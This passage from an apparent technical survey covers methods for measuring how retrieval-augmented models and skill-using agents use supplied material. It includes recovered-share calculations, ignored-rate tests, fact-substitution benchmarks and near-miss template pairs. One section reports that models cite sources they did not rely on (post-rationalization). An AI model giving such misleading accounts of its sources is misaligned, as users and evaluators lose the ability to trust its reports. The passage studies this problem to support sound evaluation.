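C and D have the same scores with retrieved and gold material, but C recovered far more of the possible gain. E and F gained equally from retrieval, but F missed most of what gold material could have added. Retrieval recall cannot replace a missing score, since a retriever can find every gold passage and the model can still answer wrongly. The no-material, retrieved and gold scores must therefore all come from the same model and tasks.

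Some real systems resemble System D. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a model answered 77.1% of questions correctly when retrieval had found less than half of the needed entities, and 91.4% when retrieval had found all of them. The researchers attribute many of the successes at low coverage to parametric knowledge.

### One result calculated two ways

Xia's results for Qwen2.5-14B on 200 HotpotQA questions provide a full worked case. The score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.241 with no material, 0.590 with retrieved passages and 0.767 with gold passages. The recovered share is

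(0.590 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.349 / 0.526 ≈ 0.66

Xia reports 0.639 for the same runs because he calculates the share separately for groups of questions and then averages the results. He sorts the 200 questions into 38 groups by recorded properties such as question type, and drops the nine groups in which gold passages did not raise the score. Before averaging the other 29 shares, he sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

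Most of the difference comes from averaging ratios. If the three scores are first averaged over the 29 groups, the share is 0.656, close to the figure for all 200 questions. Averaging the groups' shares instead gives equal weight to groups where gold passages barely help and groups where they help greatly. For example, if retrieval gains 0.60 out of a possible 0.80 in one group and nothing out of a possible 0.10 in another, the mean of the two shares is 0.38, but retrieval recovered 0.60 of a total of 0.90, or 0.67. The choice hardly matters in Xia's data, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.639 runs from 0.511 to 0.755, but it could matter a great deal on a test set with many small groups.

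The dropped groups affect the interpretation more. For each of the three models in Xia's main comparison, nine or ten of the 38 HotpotQA groups scored no higher with gold passages than with no material. All of these groups consisted of questions that compare two things. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.698 on its nine groups under both conditions, so the denominator was zero and the share was undefined. The average over the remaining groups describes only questions on which correct material helps.

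Excluding those groups can also hide harm. In the groups Xia excluded for Gemma3-12B, the score fell from 0.775 with no material to 0.651 with full context. A user would experience that loss, but the recovered share leaves it out, so Xia also reports the ordinary scores over all the questions.

The share is unstable when its denominator, the gain from correct material, is small. If a model completes 70 of 100 tasks with no material and 75 with correct material, then completing 73 with retrieved material gives a share of 0.6, and one more success raises it to 0.8.

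Clipping sets shares below 0 to 0 and shares above 1 to 1, which removes information. For a 7-billion-parameter model in Pandey's study, retrieved passages lowered accuracy by about 3 points and gold passages raised it by 4.2. Dividing the first change by the second gives a share of about −0.7, which clipping would turn into 0, as if retrieval had made no difference. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the unclipped share beside the three scores.

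### Retrieved passages against full context

Xia's main study covers five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each answered 900 questions under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. The questions came from a synthetic set with invented facts, from HotpotQA, and from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires combining facts from several passages. The retriever matched keywords and returned the top three chunks of text. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B:

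| Questions | No material | Retrieved | Full context | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (200) | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.538 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA (200) | 0.241 | 0.590 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (500) | 0.186 | 0.378 | 0.549 | 0.774 |

Retrieved passages worked better than full context on the synthetic questions and worse on the other two sets. The same was true for the other four models.

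Missing evidence explains much of the HotpotQA result. The keyword retriever found every gold passage for only 54.0% of the questions, whereas the full context always contained them all. When Xia combined keyword search with search by meaning and supplied sixteen chunks, that share rose to 80.5% and the model's score rose from 0.590 to 0.663.

Xia concludes that stronger retrieval narrows the gap, nearly closing it for some models, but does not overturn the pattern. When another model re-ranked the retrieved chunks, Gemma3-12B scored 0.665 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.668 for full context, and Llama3.1-8B scored 0.657, compared with 0.649. The retrieval scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of seven settings, chosen on the same questions. Still, they suggest that the advantage of full context on HotpotQA depended heavily on a weak retriever.

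To study the synthetic result, Xia varied the length of the input and the position of the evidence in 3,200 generated questions. The share recovered from full context fell steeply as the input grew:

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

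With retrieved passages, both Qwen models scored at or very near 1.00 at every length, and Gemma scored about 0.84. The position of the evidence mattered just as much. At 32K tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the Qwen models recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the input, about half when it was in the tenth before that, and almost nothing when it was earlier.

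Xia interprets this as a failure to locate and use evidence in long inputs. But the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the models received only about the last 4,800 tokens. Those tokens would make up 60% of an 8K input, 30% of a 16K input and 15% of a 32K input, almost exactly the shares that the Qwen models recovered. They would also cover the last tenth of a 32K input and half of the tenth before it.

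Xia set the models' context window to 32,768 tokens and left the 32K inputs out of the main comparison to avoid cut-off text. The software that ran the models may still have shortened the inputs. If it did, the full-context scores on the synthetic questions are weak evidence about the models, since that set also included inputs of 8K and 16K tokens. An evaluator can check by comparing the number of tokens sent with the software's count of tokens processed, or by placing a code word at the start of the input and asking the model to repeat it.

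Other studies report different results on how well models handle long inputs. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model about long conversation histories. It answered 22.2% of the questions correctly with up to 100,000 tokens of history, compared with 78.0% when a good retriever selected ten turns. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, Andreev (2026) found no such loss for Grok 4.3, which scored 74.16% with complete archives of 68,000 to 71,000 tokens and 69.66% with only the gold messages. Evaluators therefore have to run the full-context condition for each model and input length.

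### Gold material that is not a ceiling

Grok's higher score with the full archive may be due to chance, because the test had only 89 questions and the difference was not statistically significant. But gold material can be worse than the best possible material, because annotators mark the passages that contain the needed facts and may leave out a neighbouring sentence that makes them easier to understand. On Xia's synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with retrieved passages (0.975) than with gold ones (0.903), which gives an unclipped share of 1.08.

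The form of the material matters as well. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) gives a model condensed notes instead of raw passages. On a set of academic tasks, answers written from these notes beat answers written from the raw gold passages in more than half of the comparisons, probably because the notes fit more relevant detail into the same space.

Gold material can also make a task too easy by containing part of the solution. In *RECON* (2026), models scored 14.8% with the full context and 54.2% with a gold graph of how the facts depended on one another. The graph removes irrelevant text and lays out much of the reasoning, so the gap combines both effects. For agents that work from past cases, an extreme example is a solved copy of the same task. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), adding such copies to the store raised success on simulated household tasks from 20.07% to 38.69%. The gold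 item for the certificate task should therefore be the disk template, because a finished certificate workflow would only test whether the agent can copy.

Passages labelled as gold automatically may not contain enough to answer the question. Pandey treated any passage that contained the answer string as gold, but some may mention the answer only in passing. With these passages, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 14.6% of the questions it had failed without material. Pandey concludes that small models cannot use what they retrieve. That is probably partly true, but some passages may have been insufficient, and strict scoring also lowered the figure, which would be about 21% if partial and wordy answers counted as correct.

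### What a low share can mean

The recovered share reflects retrieval quality as well as context utilisation, despite the name Xia gives it. It falls when the retriever misses evidence, as happened on HotpotQA, even if the model makes perfect use of the material it receives.

The model can lower the share too. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared several models on questions for which the retriever had found the answer. Mistral-Nemo performed about as well as the others with no material and with a single gold document. With the full retrieved set, it scored 73.9%, 6 to 7 points below Qwen, Gemma and Llama. All the models had the same documents, so the difference lay in how Mistral-Nemo handled several documents at once, which the other two conditions don't test.

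An extra condition can help separate these causes. Andreev kept all the gold messages in the input but surrounded them with ordinary conversation, up to a fixed length. At about 4,000 tokens, Grok scored 60.67% with the retriever's own selection, 66.29% with the gold messages and surrounding conversation, and 69.66% with the gold messages alone. The first gain mostly reflects supplying missing evidence, and the second reflects removing the extra text. The gains are only five and three questions, so they illustrate the method but are not reliable estimates for Grok. Andreev also ran no condition without material, so these results can't be used to calculate a recovered share.

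### Replacing real facts with invented ones

Parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training, complicates all of these comparisons. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only questions that the model cannot answer unaided. Yang and colleagues kept only combustion questions that GPT-5 failed without a source and answered correctly with one. The models they tested still answered 23.35% correctly with no material, because a filter based on one model does not remove every question that other models can answer. The filter also makes the gain from correct material larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Filtering separately for each model gives a cleaner baseline, but the models' scores are then hard to compare because they come from different questions.

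Using invented facts avoids this trade-off. On Xia's synthetic questions, all five models scored between 0.000 and 0.022 with no material. With a baseline that low, nearly every success must come from the supplied text, and the recovered share is roughly the retrieved score divided by the gold score.

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to documents about real people, places and events. Its Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark starts from a fact, such as the date of a performance. A language model writes a document that states the fact with a placeholder instead of the date. For each run, the benchmark fills the placeholder with a substitute of the same type and changes the correct answer to match. A tested model that relies on its memory will then give the wrong answer.

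In the main tests, each question comes with its gold documents and up to nine distractors. Four distractors concern unrelated subjects, four concern similar ones, and one makes a general statement that may conflict with the specific fact. No retriever is involved, so the scores reflect the model alone. The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions of three kinds: picking out one fact among distractors, combining facts from several documents, and drawing a conclusion that no document states. These are some of the English results, in percent:

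| Model | Overall | Picking out | Combining | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.89 | 94.89 | 85.32 | 76.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.96 | 93.18 | 82.13 | 76.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.27 | 83.95 | 69.41 | 68.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.16 | 81.90 | 56.76 | 61.00 |

All four models are old by late 2026, so the differences between the tasks are more informative than the ranking. Even when given the right documents, the best model missed about one in four reasoning questions. The GPT-4.1 figure is less certain than the rest. It was 60.79% in the 2025 preprint of *PRGB Benchmark*. GPT-4o's score changed by a similar amount, while the other models' scores stayed the same.

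Tan and colleagues ask each question with three different substitute values. When they tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, the models answered about 30% of the questions correctly with some values and incorrectly with others. A test with one value per question would have recorded each of these as simply a success or a failure.

The type of distractor mattered more for the small models. On the Chinese questions that ask for one fact, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.33% when all five distractors concerned unrelated subjects, and 80.83% when the distractors were a mixture that included similar subjects and a general statement. Qwen2.5 72B fell only from 95.58% to 92.92%.

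Substituted values can make documents absurd. In one example, the question was when Mozart performed the Turkish March, and a distractor described the modern singer Bobby McFerrin performing it in 1783. GPT-4o wrongly gave McFerrin's date. But a model might also reasonably reject a document that it recognises as false, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to use the material. Keyword scoring also penalises some correct but less precise answers, such as a month and year without the day.

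An evaluator can adapt the method to templates by changing names that the model may know from training. If the certificate task's store used an invented name for the step that opens a ticket, an agent could produce a working file only by taking that name from the retrieved material. A working file would therefore show that the agent had used the template for that detail, though the agent could still have kept the disk check.

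## Detecting helpful examples that the model ignores

A low recovered share can mean that the agent overlooked a good example or tried it and failed. To count the overlooked examples, an evaluator must first identify which examples would have helped.

### A test for helpfulness

An example is *helpful* for a task if the agent succeeds more often over repeated runs when the evaluator forces the example into its context than when the example is absent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores skills similarly, by the difference between runs with and without them. The study used 87 tasks and nine pairings of a model with a *harness*, the software that manages an agent's context and tool calls. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped in some pairings and hurt in others. A "helpful" label, like the utility of a passage, therefore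 applies only to the setup the evaluator tested.

A relevance ranking cannot replace the test. When Cheng and colleagues compared alternative skills for the same task, a lower-ranked skill beat the top-ranked one in 23.19% of cases.

Each condition needs enough runs to rule out luck. Suppose an example makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time either way. With five runs per condition, the example will appear to help on 38% of such tasks. Requiring at least three extra successes out of five reduces this to about 5%, but misses examples that help only a little.

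The test also misses a helpful example if the model ignores it even when it is in the context, because the two success rates will be equal and the example will look useless. Evaluators can reduce this risk by telling the model in the forced runs to follow the example, or by checking whether the example helps a different model.

The *ignored rate* comes from a fresh set of ordinary runs, in which the example is among the retrieved candidates and the agent decides what to do with it:

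ignored rate = runs in which the agent did not open or did not follow the example / all runs on tasks with a helpful example

Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have a helpful example, and the evaluator runs each task ten times. In the 400 runs on those 40 tasks, the agent never opens the example in 120 and opens it without following it in 60, so the ignored rate is 45%. If the evaluator counted all 100 tasks and the agent had skipped every unhelpful example, the rate would be 78%, even though the agent was right to ignore the example in 600 of those 780 runs.

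### Why an unchanged answer does not prove neglect

Checking whether the example changed the answer can't replace examining the traces, because a model that already gives an answer without the passage will give the same one when the passage confirms it.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, found signs of such confirmation inside three models. They compared each model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which it computes its next word, with and without a document. Relevant documents changed the hidden state only a little. On questions that the models could answer unaided, relevant documents usually raised the probability that the models assigned to their responses, an effect that the answers alone would not show.

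Yeh and Li also interpret the small hidden-state shifts on harder questions as a sign that relevant documents often fail to influence the model, but their own results make this doubtful. When given a relevant document, Gemma3-27B correctly answered 65.2% of the trivia questions it had answered wrongly without documents. A small shift can evidently accompany a large change in the answers, so it is a poor test of whether the model ignored a document.

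A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the document's content either, since a document can change an answer without contributing anything to it. When given a random document, Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer without one.

### Never opened, not followed, or followed without effect

An agent can waste a retrieved example in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

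| What happened | Evidence | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the example | The log contains no loading call for it | The example's name and description were enough |
| The agent opened it but did not follow it | The log contains the call, but the later actions leave out the example's steps | The agent had a good reason to depart from it |
| The agent followed it without effect | The actions match the steps, but success is no higher than without the example | The agent would have taken those steps anyway |

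Only the first two cases count towards the ignored rate. The third is a failure to benefit from the example, possibly because the agent adapted it badly. The first case cannot occur if the harness puts the full text of every retrieved item into the prompt, so the evaluator only needs to confirm that nothing cut the text off.

To judge whether an agent followed an example, an evaluator needs a list of the steps the example prescribes. For the disk template, these might be a nightly trigger, a check against a threshold, one ticket per item and an email to the owner. Mentioning the template doesn't show that the agent followed it. *SkillsBench* (2026), the benchmark from which Cheng and colleagues took their tasks, reports that in some harnesses the agent acknowledges a skill's content and then proceeds without invoking it.

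*Skill-Use* (2026) separately scores whether an agent opens the right skill (trigger), how fully it carries out the prescribed steps (compliance), and whether it avoids forbidden actions (boundary). Even when agents had opened the skill, the best compliance score was 0.638. In one of the two harnesses tested, a group of mid-range open models opened the right skill on only about a third of tasks, but once they had opened it, they complied as well as models with twice their overall score. Clearer skill descriptions might help those models, but rewriting the steps would do little.

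The other harness made skills easier to select but harder to carry through, so the relative frequency of the two failures depends partly on the harness. The selection problem described earlier also affects compliance scores, because they cover only the tasks on which the agent opened the skill, and those tasks may be easier.

### How often agents open the right skill

The largest of these tests of loading is SRA-Bench, which Su and colleagues built to study skill retrieval. Its 5,400 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and cover theorems, formal logic, tool use, medical calculation, competition mathematics and programming. A language model drafted a skill for each recurring kind of problem, and experts then corrected it, generalized it and removed anything that would give away a benchmark answer. The researchers mixed the resulting 636 gold skills with 25,626 skills from public websites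 to make a store of 26,262.

The benchmark measures the three stages separately: retrieval (whether the gold skill is among the candidates), incorporation (whether the agent brings it into its context) and application (whether the skill then improves the result). The average scores of all six open models tested rose by 14 to 23 percentage points when the models were given the gold skills directly, so many of the skills were helpful in the sense defined above.

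To study incorporation, Su and colleagues used keyword search to find 50 candidate skills for each task. The agent saw only the skills' names and descriptions, but could open any skill in full. The table gives the share of tasks on which each of five models, out of the eight, opened at least one skill.

| Model | Gold skill among the candidates | Gold skill missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% |
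| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% |

Su and colleagues conclude that most models are not reliably sensitive to whether a relevant skill is available. Llama-8B opened a skill on most tasks regardless of the candidates, and Llama-70B opened skills slightly more often when the right one was missing. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were much more selective. When the right skill was available and GPT-5.4 opened any skill, it chose the right one about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for Llama-8B.

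The gap for GPT-5.4 may overstate its selectivity, because the two columns cover different tasks. GPT-5.4 opened a skill on only 0.4% of the logic tasks, and logic was the subject where keyword search most often left the gold skill out of its top ten. GPT-5.4 opened skills on 74.7% of the medical calculations, where the search did much better. Running each task twice, once with the gold skill among the candidates and once without it, would separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the subject.

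GPT-5.4 opened no skills on 63.4% of the tasks where the right skill was available, but it could solve many of those tasks without help. Figures like this therefore don't measure how often a model ignores helpful examples.

### Whether agents open skills when they need them

Su and colleagues also tested whether models open skills more often on tasks they cannot do alone. They took the 4,520 tasks with a gold skill among the candidates and divided them by whether the same model had answered correctly without skills. Across all eight models, the loading rate was 36.9% in both groups.

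The exact match is partly a coincidence of pooling the models. Llama-8B opened skills very often and failed many tasks, which raises the combined rate for failed tasks. Individually, six of the eight models opened skills slightly or considerably less often on tasks they had failed. GPT-5.4 opened them more often on tasks it had failed (40.2%) than on the others (34.4%), but this difference is small for an agent that is supposed to seek help when it needs it.

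GPT-5.4 opened the gold skill on 37.0% of the tasks it had failed unaided and left it unopened on the other 63.0%. The second figure is the closest to an ignored rate for this model, but Su and colleagues did not report forced runs for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how many of the unopened skills would have helped.

Equal loading rates could arise because a model predicts its own failures poorly, and it might still seek help when it detects a difficulty. For example, a model that makes a confident mistake in a medical calculation has no reason to look for a calculator. The division into two groups is also noisy if it rests on one run per task, since the models' outputs were partly random and some failures would have become successes on a second try.

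An evaluator could test this explanation by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before it sees the candidates. If the model loads skills more often when its estimate is low, its loading depends on how likely it thinks success is, and better estimates should improve its choices. If loading does not vary with the estimate, the fault is in how the agent decides to load. Either way, the skill stays unopened and the result for the user is the same. If opening a skill takes little time and compute, a simple remedy is to have the agent open the best candidate even when its estimate is high.

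### What happens as distractors accumulate

In another experiment, Su and colleagues always included the gold skill and added zero, two, four or eight distractors. They took these from the top results of a keyword search and a search by meaning, so the distractors looked plausible, and then shuffled the order.

When the prompt contained every skill in full, success fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. The gold skill was already in the prompt, so the loss must have come from failing to pick out the right procedure or follow it. Success was more stable when the agents saw only names and descriptions and chose which skills to open. Larger models were not consistently better at resisting the distractors. Including full skills also makes the prompt much longer, so this experiment does not show how much of the harm came from misleading procedures and how much from length.

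The same trade-off appeared with real search results. Adding the full text of more retrieved skills to the prompt helped at first, because the right skill was more likely to be included, but performance then declined. Performance stayed steadier as the list grew when agents chose which skills to open.

### Removing and altering the material

Logs record what an agent opened, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether a step that matches an example came from that example or from the model's training. The evaluator can find out by changing the example and checking how the output changes, if at all.

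The simplest change is to remove one item and leave the rest of the list alone. If the success rate over repeated runs falls, the item was contributing. If the rate stays the same, the agent may still have been using the item, because another one can take its place. In the certificate agent's list, for example, the memory template could replace the disk template. The evaluator should therefore also remove near-duplicates together.

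Altering a detail is more precise, and works like the invented step name suggested earlier. If the evaluator changes the disk template's start time from 02:00 to 03:40, which no model would choose by itself, and the new workflow starts at 03:40, the agent took that detail from the template. To test whether the agent also took the structure, the evaluator can swap the ticket and the email in the template and check whether they are swapped in the output.

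Unchanged output after an alteration is harder to interpret. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model which relied on a document may respond to an altered version by using another document or its memory, and so reach the same answer. Removing other sources of the same fact prevents the model from using another document, and testing with invented facts prevents it from answering from memory.

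*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) applied controlled changes of this kind to agents that learn from stored experience. The agents consistently depended on raw records of earlier attempts but often overlooked or misread summaries of them. The paper attributes this partly to vague summaries and partly to tasks the model can handle from its training alone. Ignoring a summary on those tasks would not count as neglect under the test for helpfulness.

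### Material that contradicts what the model knows

A stronger alteration is to supply a statement that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as Tan and colleagues did by substituting values. Many researchers have created such conflicts by editing simple facts.

In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) argue that these artificial conflicts give a distorted picture. They built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs, each containing a real claim and a piece of evidence. Most of the evidence was found by web search. Annotators recorded whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "None", once without the evidence and once with it.

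The ACU measure uses answer probabilities instead of final answers. For each of the three possible answers, it divides the change in probability caused by the evidence by the largest change possible in that direction. The result is positive if the change agrees with the evidence and negative if it goes against it. The score is the average of the three results.

Suppose refuting evidence lowers the probability of "True" from 0.80 to 0.55, raises "False" from 0.10 to 0.35 and leaves "None" at 0.10. Divided by the largest change possible in the same direction, the changes are 0.25/0.80 = 0.31 for "True" and 0.25/0.90 = 0.28 for "False". Both count as positive because they match the evidence, so ACU is (0.31 + 0.28 + 0)/3, or about 0.20. The model still answers "True", so comparing only its answers would show no effect.

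On two artificial datasets, refuting evidence often pushed the models further from what the evidence stated, but this rarely happened on DRUID. Conflicts were also less common in DRUID's real data, though still frequent. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 58.09% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97.41% in the artificial dataset CounterFact. The study tested only two small models, neither of them recent.

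*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark by an overlapping team, covers eleven models, including GPT-4.1. It tests seven techniques for changing how models use context, such as special prompts and further training. Each question comes with a gold passage, a passage that conflicts with the model's knowledge, or an irrelevant passage. With a gold or conflicting passage, the model scores 1 if it gives the answer in the passage. With an irrelevant passage, it scores 1 if it keeps the answer it gave without a passage.

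Techniques that raised scores on gold and conflicting passages mostly lowered scores on irrelevant ones, and vice versa. On Natural Questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with further training scored 74.22% on gold and conflicting passages but 46.28% on irrelevant ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked the passage's relevance and its own answer in separate steps scored 59.14% on gold and conflicting passages and 73.32% on irrelevant ones. When scores were averaged over all three kinds of passage, the techniques brought almost no gain on Natural Questions or DRUID.

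Artificial conflicts again made the techniques look more effective than they were. On CounterFact, three of them brought every model to a nearly perfect score on conflicting passages, but they achieved nothing comparable on the more realistic data.

CUB's score for gold passages also needs careful interpretation, because in CounterFact these passages state facts that the models had mostly memorised, so a model could score 1 without reading them. Scores on the conflicting passages are better evidence of context use, although a model may have good reason to reject those passages, as with the substituted values. For an agent that works from company records, the fairest test uses plausible local conflicts, such as a policy whose approval limit differs from the usual figure.

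### Agents that neglect stored preferences

User preferences are a good test of whether a model ignores helpful examples, because the user's history may require a different answer from the one common sense suggests. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this with a simulated household robot. In the first stage, the robot received complete instructions that also explained the user's preferences, and it stored a record of each task. In the second, it had to reach the same goal in the same scene from a vague request, such as one for the user's usual remote-work setup. The five records supplied to the robot always included the right one, so failures could not be due to retrieval.

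| Model | Full instructions | Vague request, one record needed | Vague request, two records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The first column shows that the models could usually carry out the tasks, so most of the drop comes from using the records to interpret the request. The two-record tasks combine two goals and are longer, which accounts for some of the drop in the last column. Agents could usually work out which cup a user meant by "favourite cup". They did much worse with routines that involved several objects and places, and adding more records to the context lowered their performance further.

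The traces show that agents ignored the record in some of the failures. Asked to prepare for playtime, an agent put the toys on a table in the TV room, although the user's recorded preference was the bench. Another agent ignored the record for an "afternoon refresh setup" and correctly guessed a jug and a cup. Success rates therefore understate how often agents ignore records whenever the user's preference is also the obvious choice. An evaluator can avoid this undercount by testing preferences that a sensible guess would get wrong.

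The form of the records mattered for the smaller models. Replacing full records with summaries left GPT-4o's success rate at 83.3% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.3% to 43.3%. The study attributes the drop to losing the step-by-step actions, which had also served as worked examples. These percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so the sample was probably small. The result still fits the earlier finding that agents make better use of raw experience than of summaries.

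### Why a citation does not show use

Many systems ask the model to cite the item behind each statement, but these citations are not a reliable record of which items the model used. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains, a model may answer from memory and then attach a citation that is plausible or even correct. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They distinguish a correct citation, which points to a document that supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose document must also have influenced the statement.

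They tested Command R+, a model built for retrieval, by copying a few words from its answer into a different document and running the question again. When the model had originally judged that document relevant but had not cited it, it cited the altered version in 57% of cases.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, though the Ledger article was still in its context.

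Between 9.1% and 14.8% of the citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better.

Another version of the test added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. In the control, which left out the added words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Without that control, the 79–90% rate would look like severe post-rationalization.

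Wallat and colleagues found a much higher rate than Khan and Bhuyan, probably mostly because the models and prompts differed. The missing control does not explain the difference, because the control rate is zero by design for passages that the model had not cited. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers that repeated the earlier statement, but a similar filter would raise Khan and Bhuyan's 14% on Natural Questions only to about 20%.

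Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the citations may have moved simply because the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages, and the passage it cited now contained the words. The model may well have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. A moved citation therefore shows that citations are unreliable evidence of use, but not that the model answered from memory.

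The same caution applies when the certificate agent reports that it based its workflow on the disk template. To check the report, the evaluator can alter the template and see whether the workflow changes with it.

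## Detecting templates and past cases applied where they do not fit

An agent can also fail by *misapplication*, which means following a retrieved procedure whose conditions the task does not meet, or keeping details of the old case that should have changed. If the certificate agent copies the renewal template, it will build a workflow that renews certificates, although the employee asked for tickets and emails. If it starts from the disk template but emails certificate owners under the subject line "Low disk space", it has followed the right procedure but kept a detail from the old case.

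A success rate does not reveal either mistake, because the agent might have failed without any template, and a workflow with the wrong subject line may still pass its test.

### Building near-miss pairs

To test for misapplication, an evaluator can write pairs of tasks that look alike but need different procedures. One task might ask for tickets and emails about certificates that expire within thirty days, and the other might ask the agent to renew those certificates automatically. The disk template suits the first task, and the renewal template suits the second. Each template is a *near-miss* for the other task, meaning that it looks suitable but its procedure is wrong.

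The evaluator runs every task with no template, with the right template and with the near-miss. The evaluator puts the template's text directly into the context, so neither the retriever nor the agent's loading decision affects the result. Each template is right for one task and a near-miss for the other, so the right-template and near-miss conditions contain the same texts, and length or writing quality can't explain a difference in results between them.

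An expert should confirm that each near-miss does not fit, because an item that annotators did not mark as gold may still be useful. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the annotated one. As the pools grew, annotated skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used, but task success rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Either other skills worked just as well or many of the tasks needed no skill.

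Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for such pairs because their tasks often resemble the stored cases so closely that copying works. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 29.9% of simulated household tasks unaided and 83.6% when it received records of similar past attempts. Ferraz and colleagues point out that the benchmark's test tasks come from the same six types as its training tasks. They also report that agents trained to use past attempts often cope well with experience that is imperfect but relevant. A near-miss is a harder test because it involves a relevant subject but the wrong procedure for the task.

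### Harm rate and carry-over rate

Two scores summarise the results:

harm rate = tasks solved without the template but failed with it / tasks solved without the template

carry-over rate = old values left in the output / old values that should have changed

To measure the carry-over rate, the evaluator lists in advance which values in each template the new task must change, then searches the outputs for them. This works best with distinctive values such as "Low disk space", since a search for "30" will also find the thirty days that the employee asked for. A start time of 02:00 does not count as carry-over if it also suits the new task.

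Here is a constructed example with 20 tasks, in which each template contains five values that must change:

| | No template | Right template | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Solved without a template, failed with this one | – | 1 | 4 |
| Failed without a template, solved with this one | – | 4 | 1 |
| Old values left in the outputs, out of 100 | – | 8 | 30 |
| Harm rate | – | 1/12 = 8% | 4/12 = 33% |
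| Carry-over rate | – | 8% | 30% |

The near-miss harmed four tasks and helped one, a split that the net drop of three solved tasks does not show. The carry-over rate is useful even where the agent succeeded, because it counts leftover values that the tests may miss. If five of the eight values left over from the right templates were subject lines in workflows that passed their tests, the success rate would count those workflows as correct.

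A harmless template can show a high harm rate by chance. If an agent solves every task 80% of the time with or without a template, one run per condition will give a harm rate of about 20%. The evaluator should therefore run the no-template condition twice and calculate the same rate between those two runs. If two of the 12 solved tasks fail on the second run, the harm rate is 33% with the near-miss and 17% with no template, and 12 tasks are too few to establish a difference of that size.

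A harm rate above the chance level does not prove that the agent followed the near-miss, because extra text can also distract a model. Examining the outputs can distinguish these causes. If a failed workflow contains renewal steps, the agent followed the renewal template, but if it checks certificates and calculates the dates wrongly, the agent probably did not follow the template.

### A wrong skill on 199 tasks

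Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment to this design in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 199 tasks in mathematics, logic, medical calculation and theorem-based questions. They ran each task with no skill, with its gold skill, and with the highest-ranked wrong skill from a keyword search. The model had the skill's text in its context but was free to ignore it.

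The model solved 81.4% of the tasks with no skill, 83.4% with the gold skill and 78.4% with the wrong one. The 3-point drop for the wrong skill could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 1.0. Comparing the runs task by task gives more detail:

| Change from the run with no skill | Gold skill | Wrong skill |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer became wrong | 9 | 12 |
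| Wrong answer became right | 13 | 6 |
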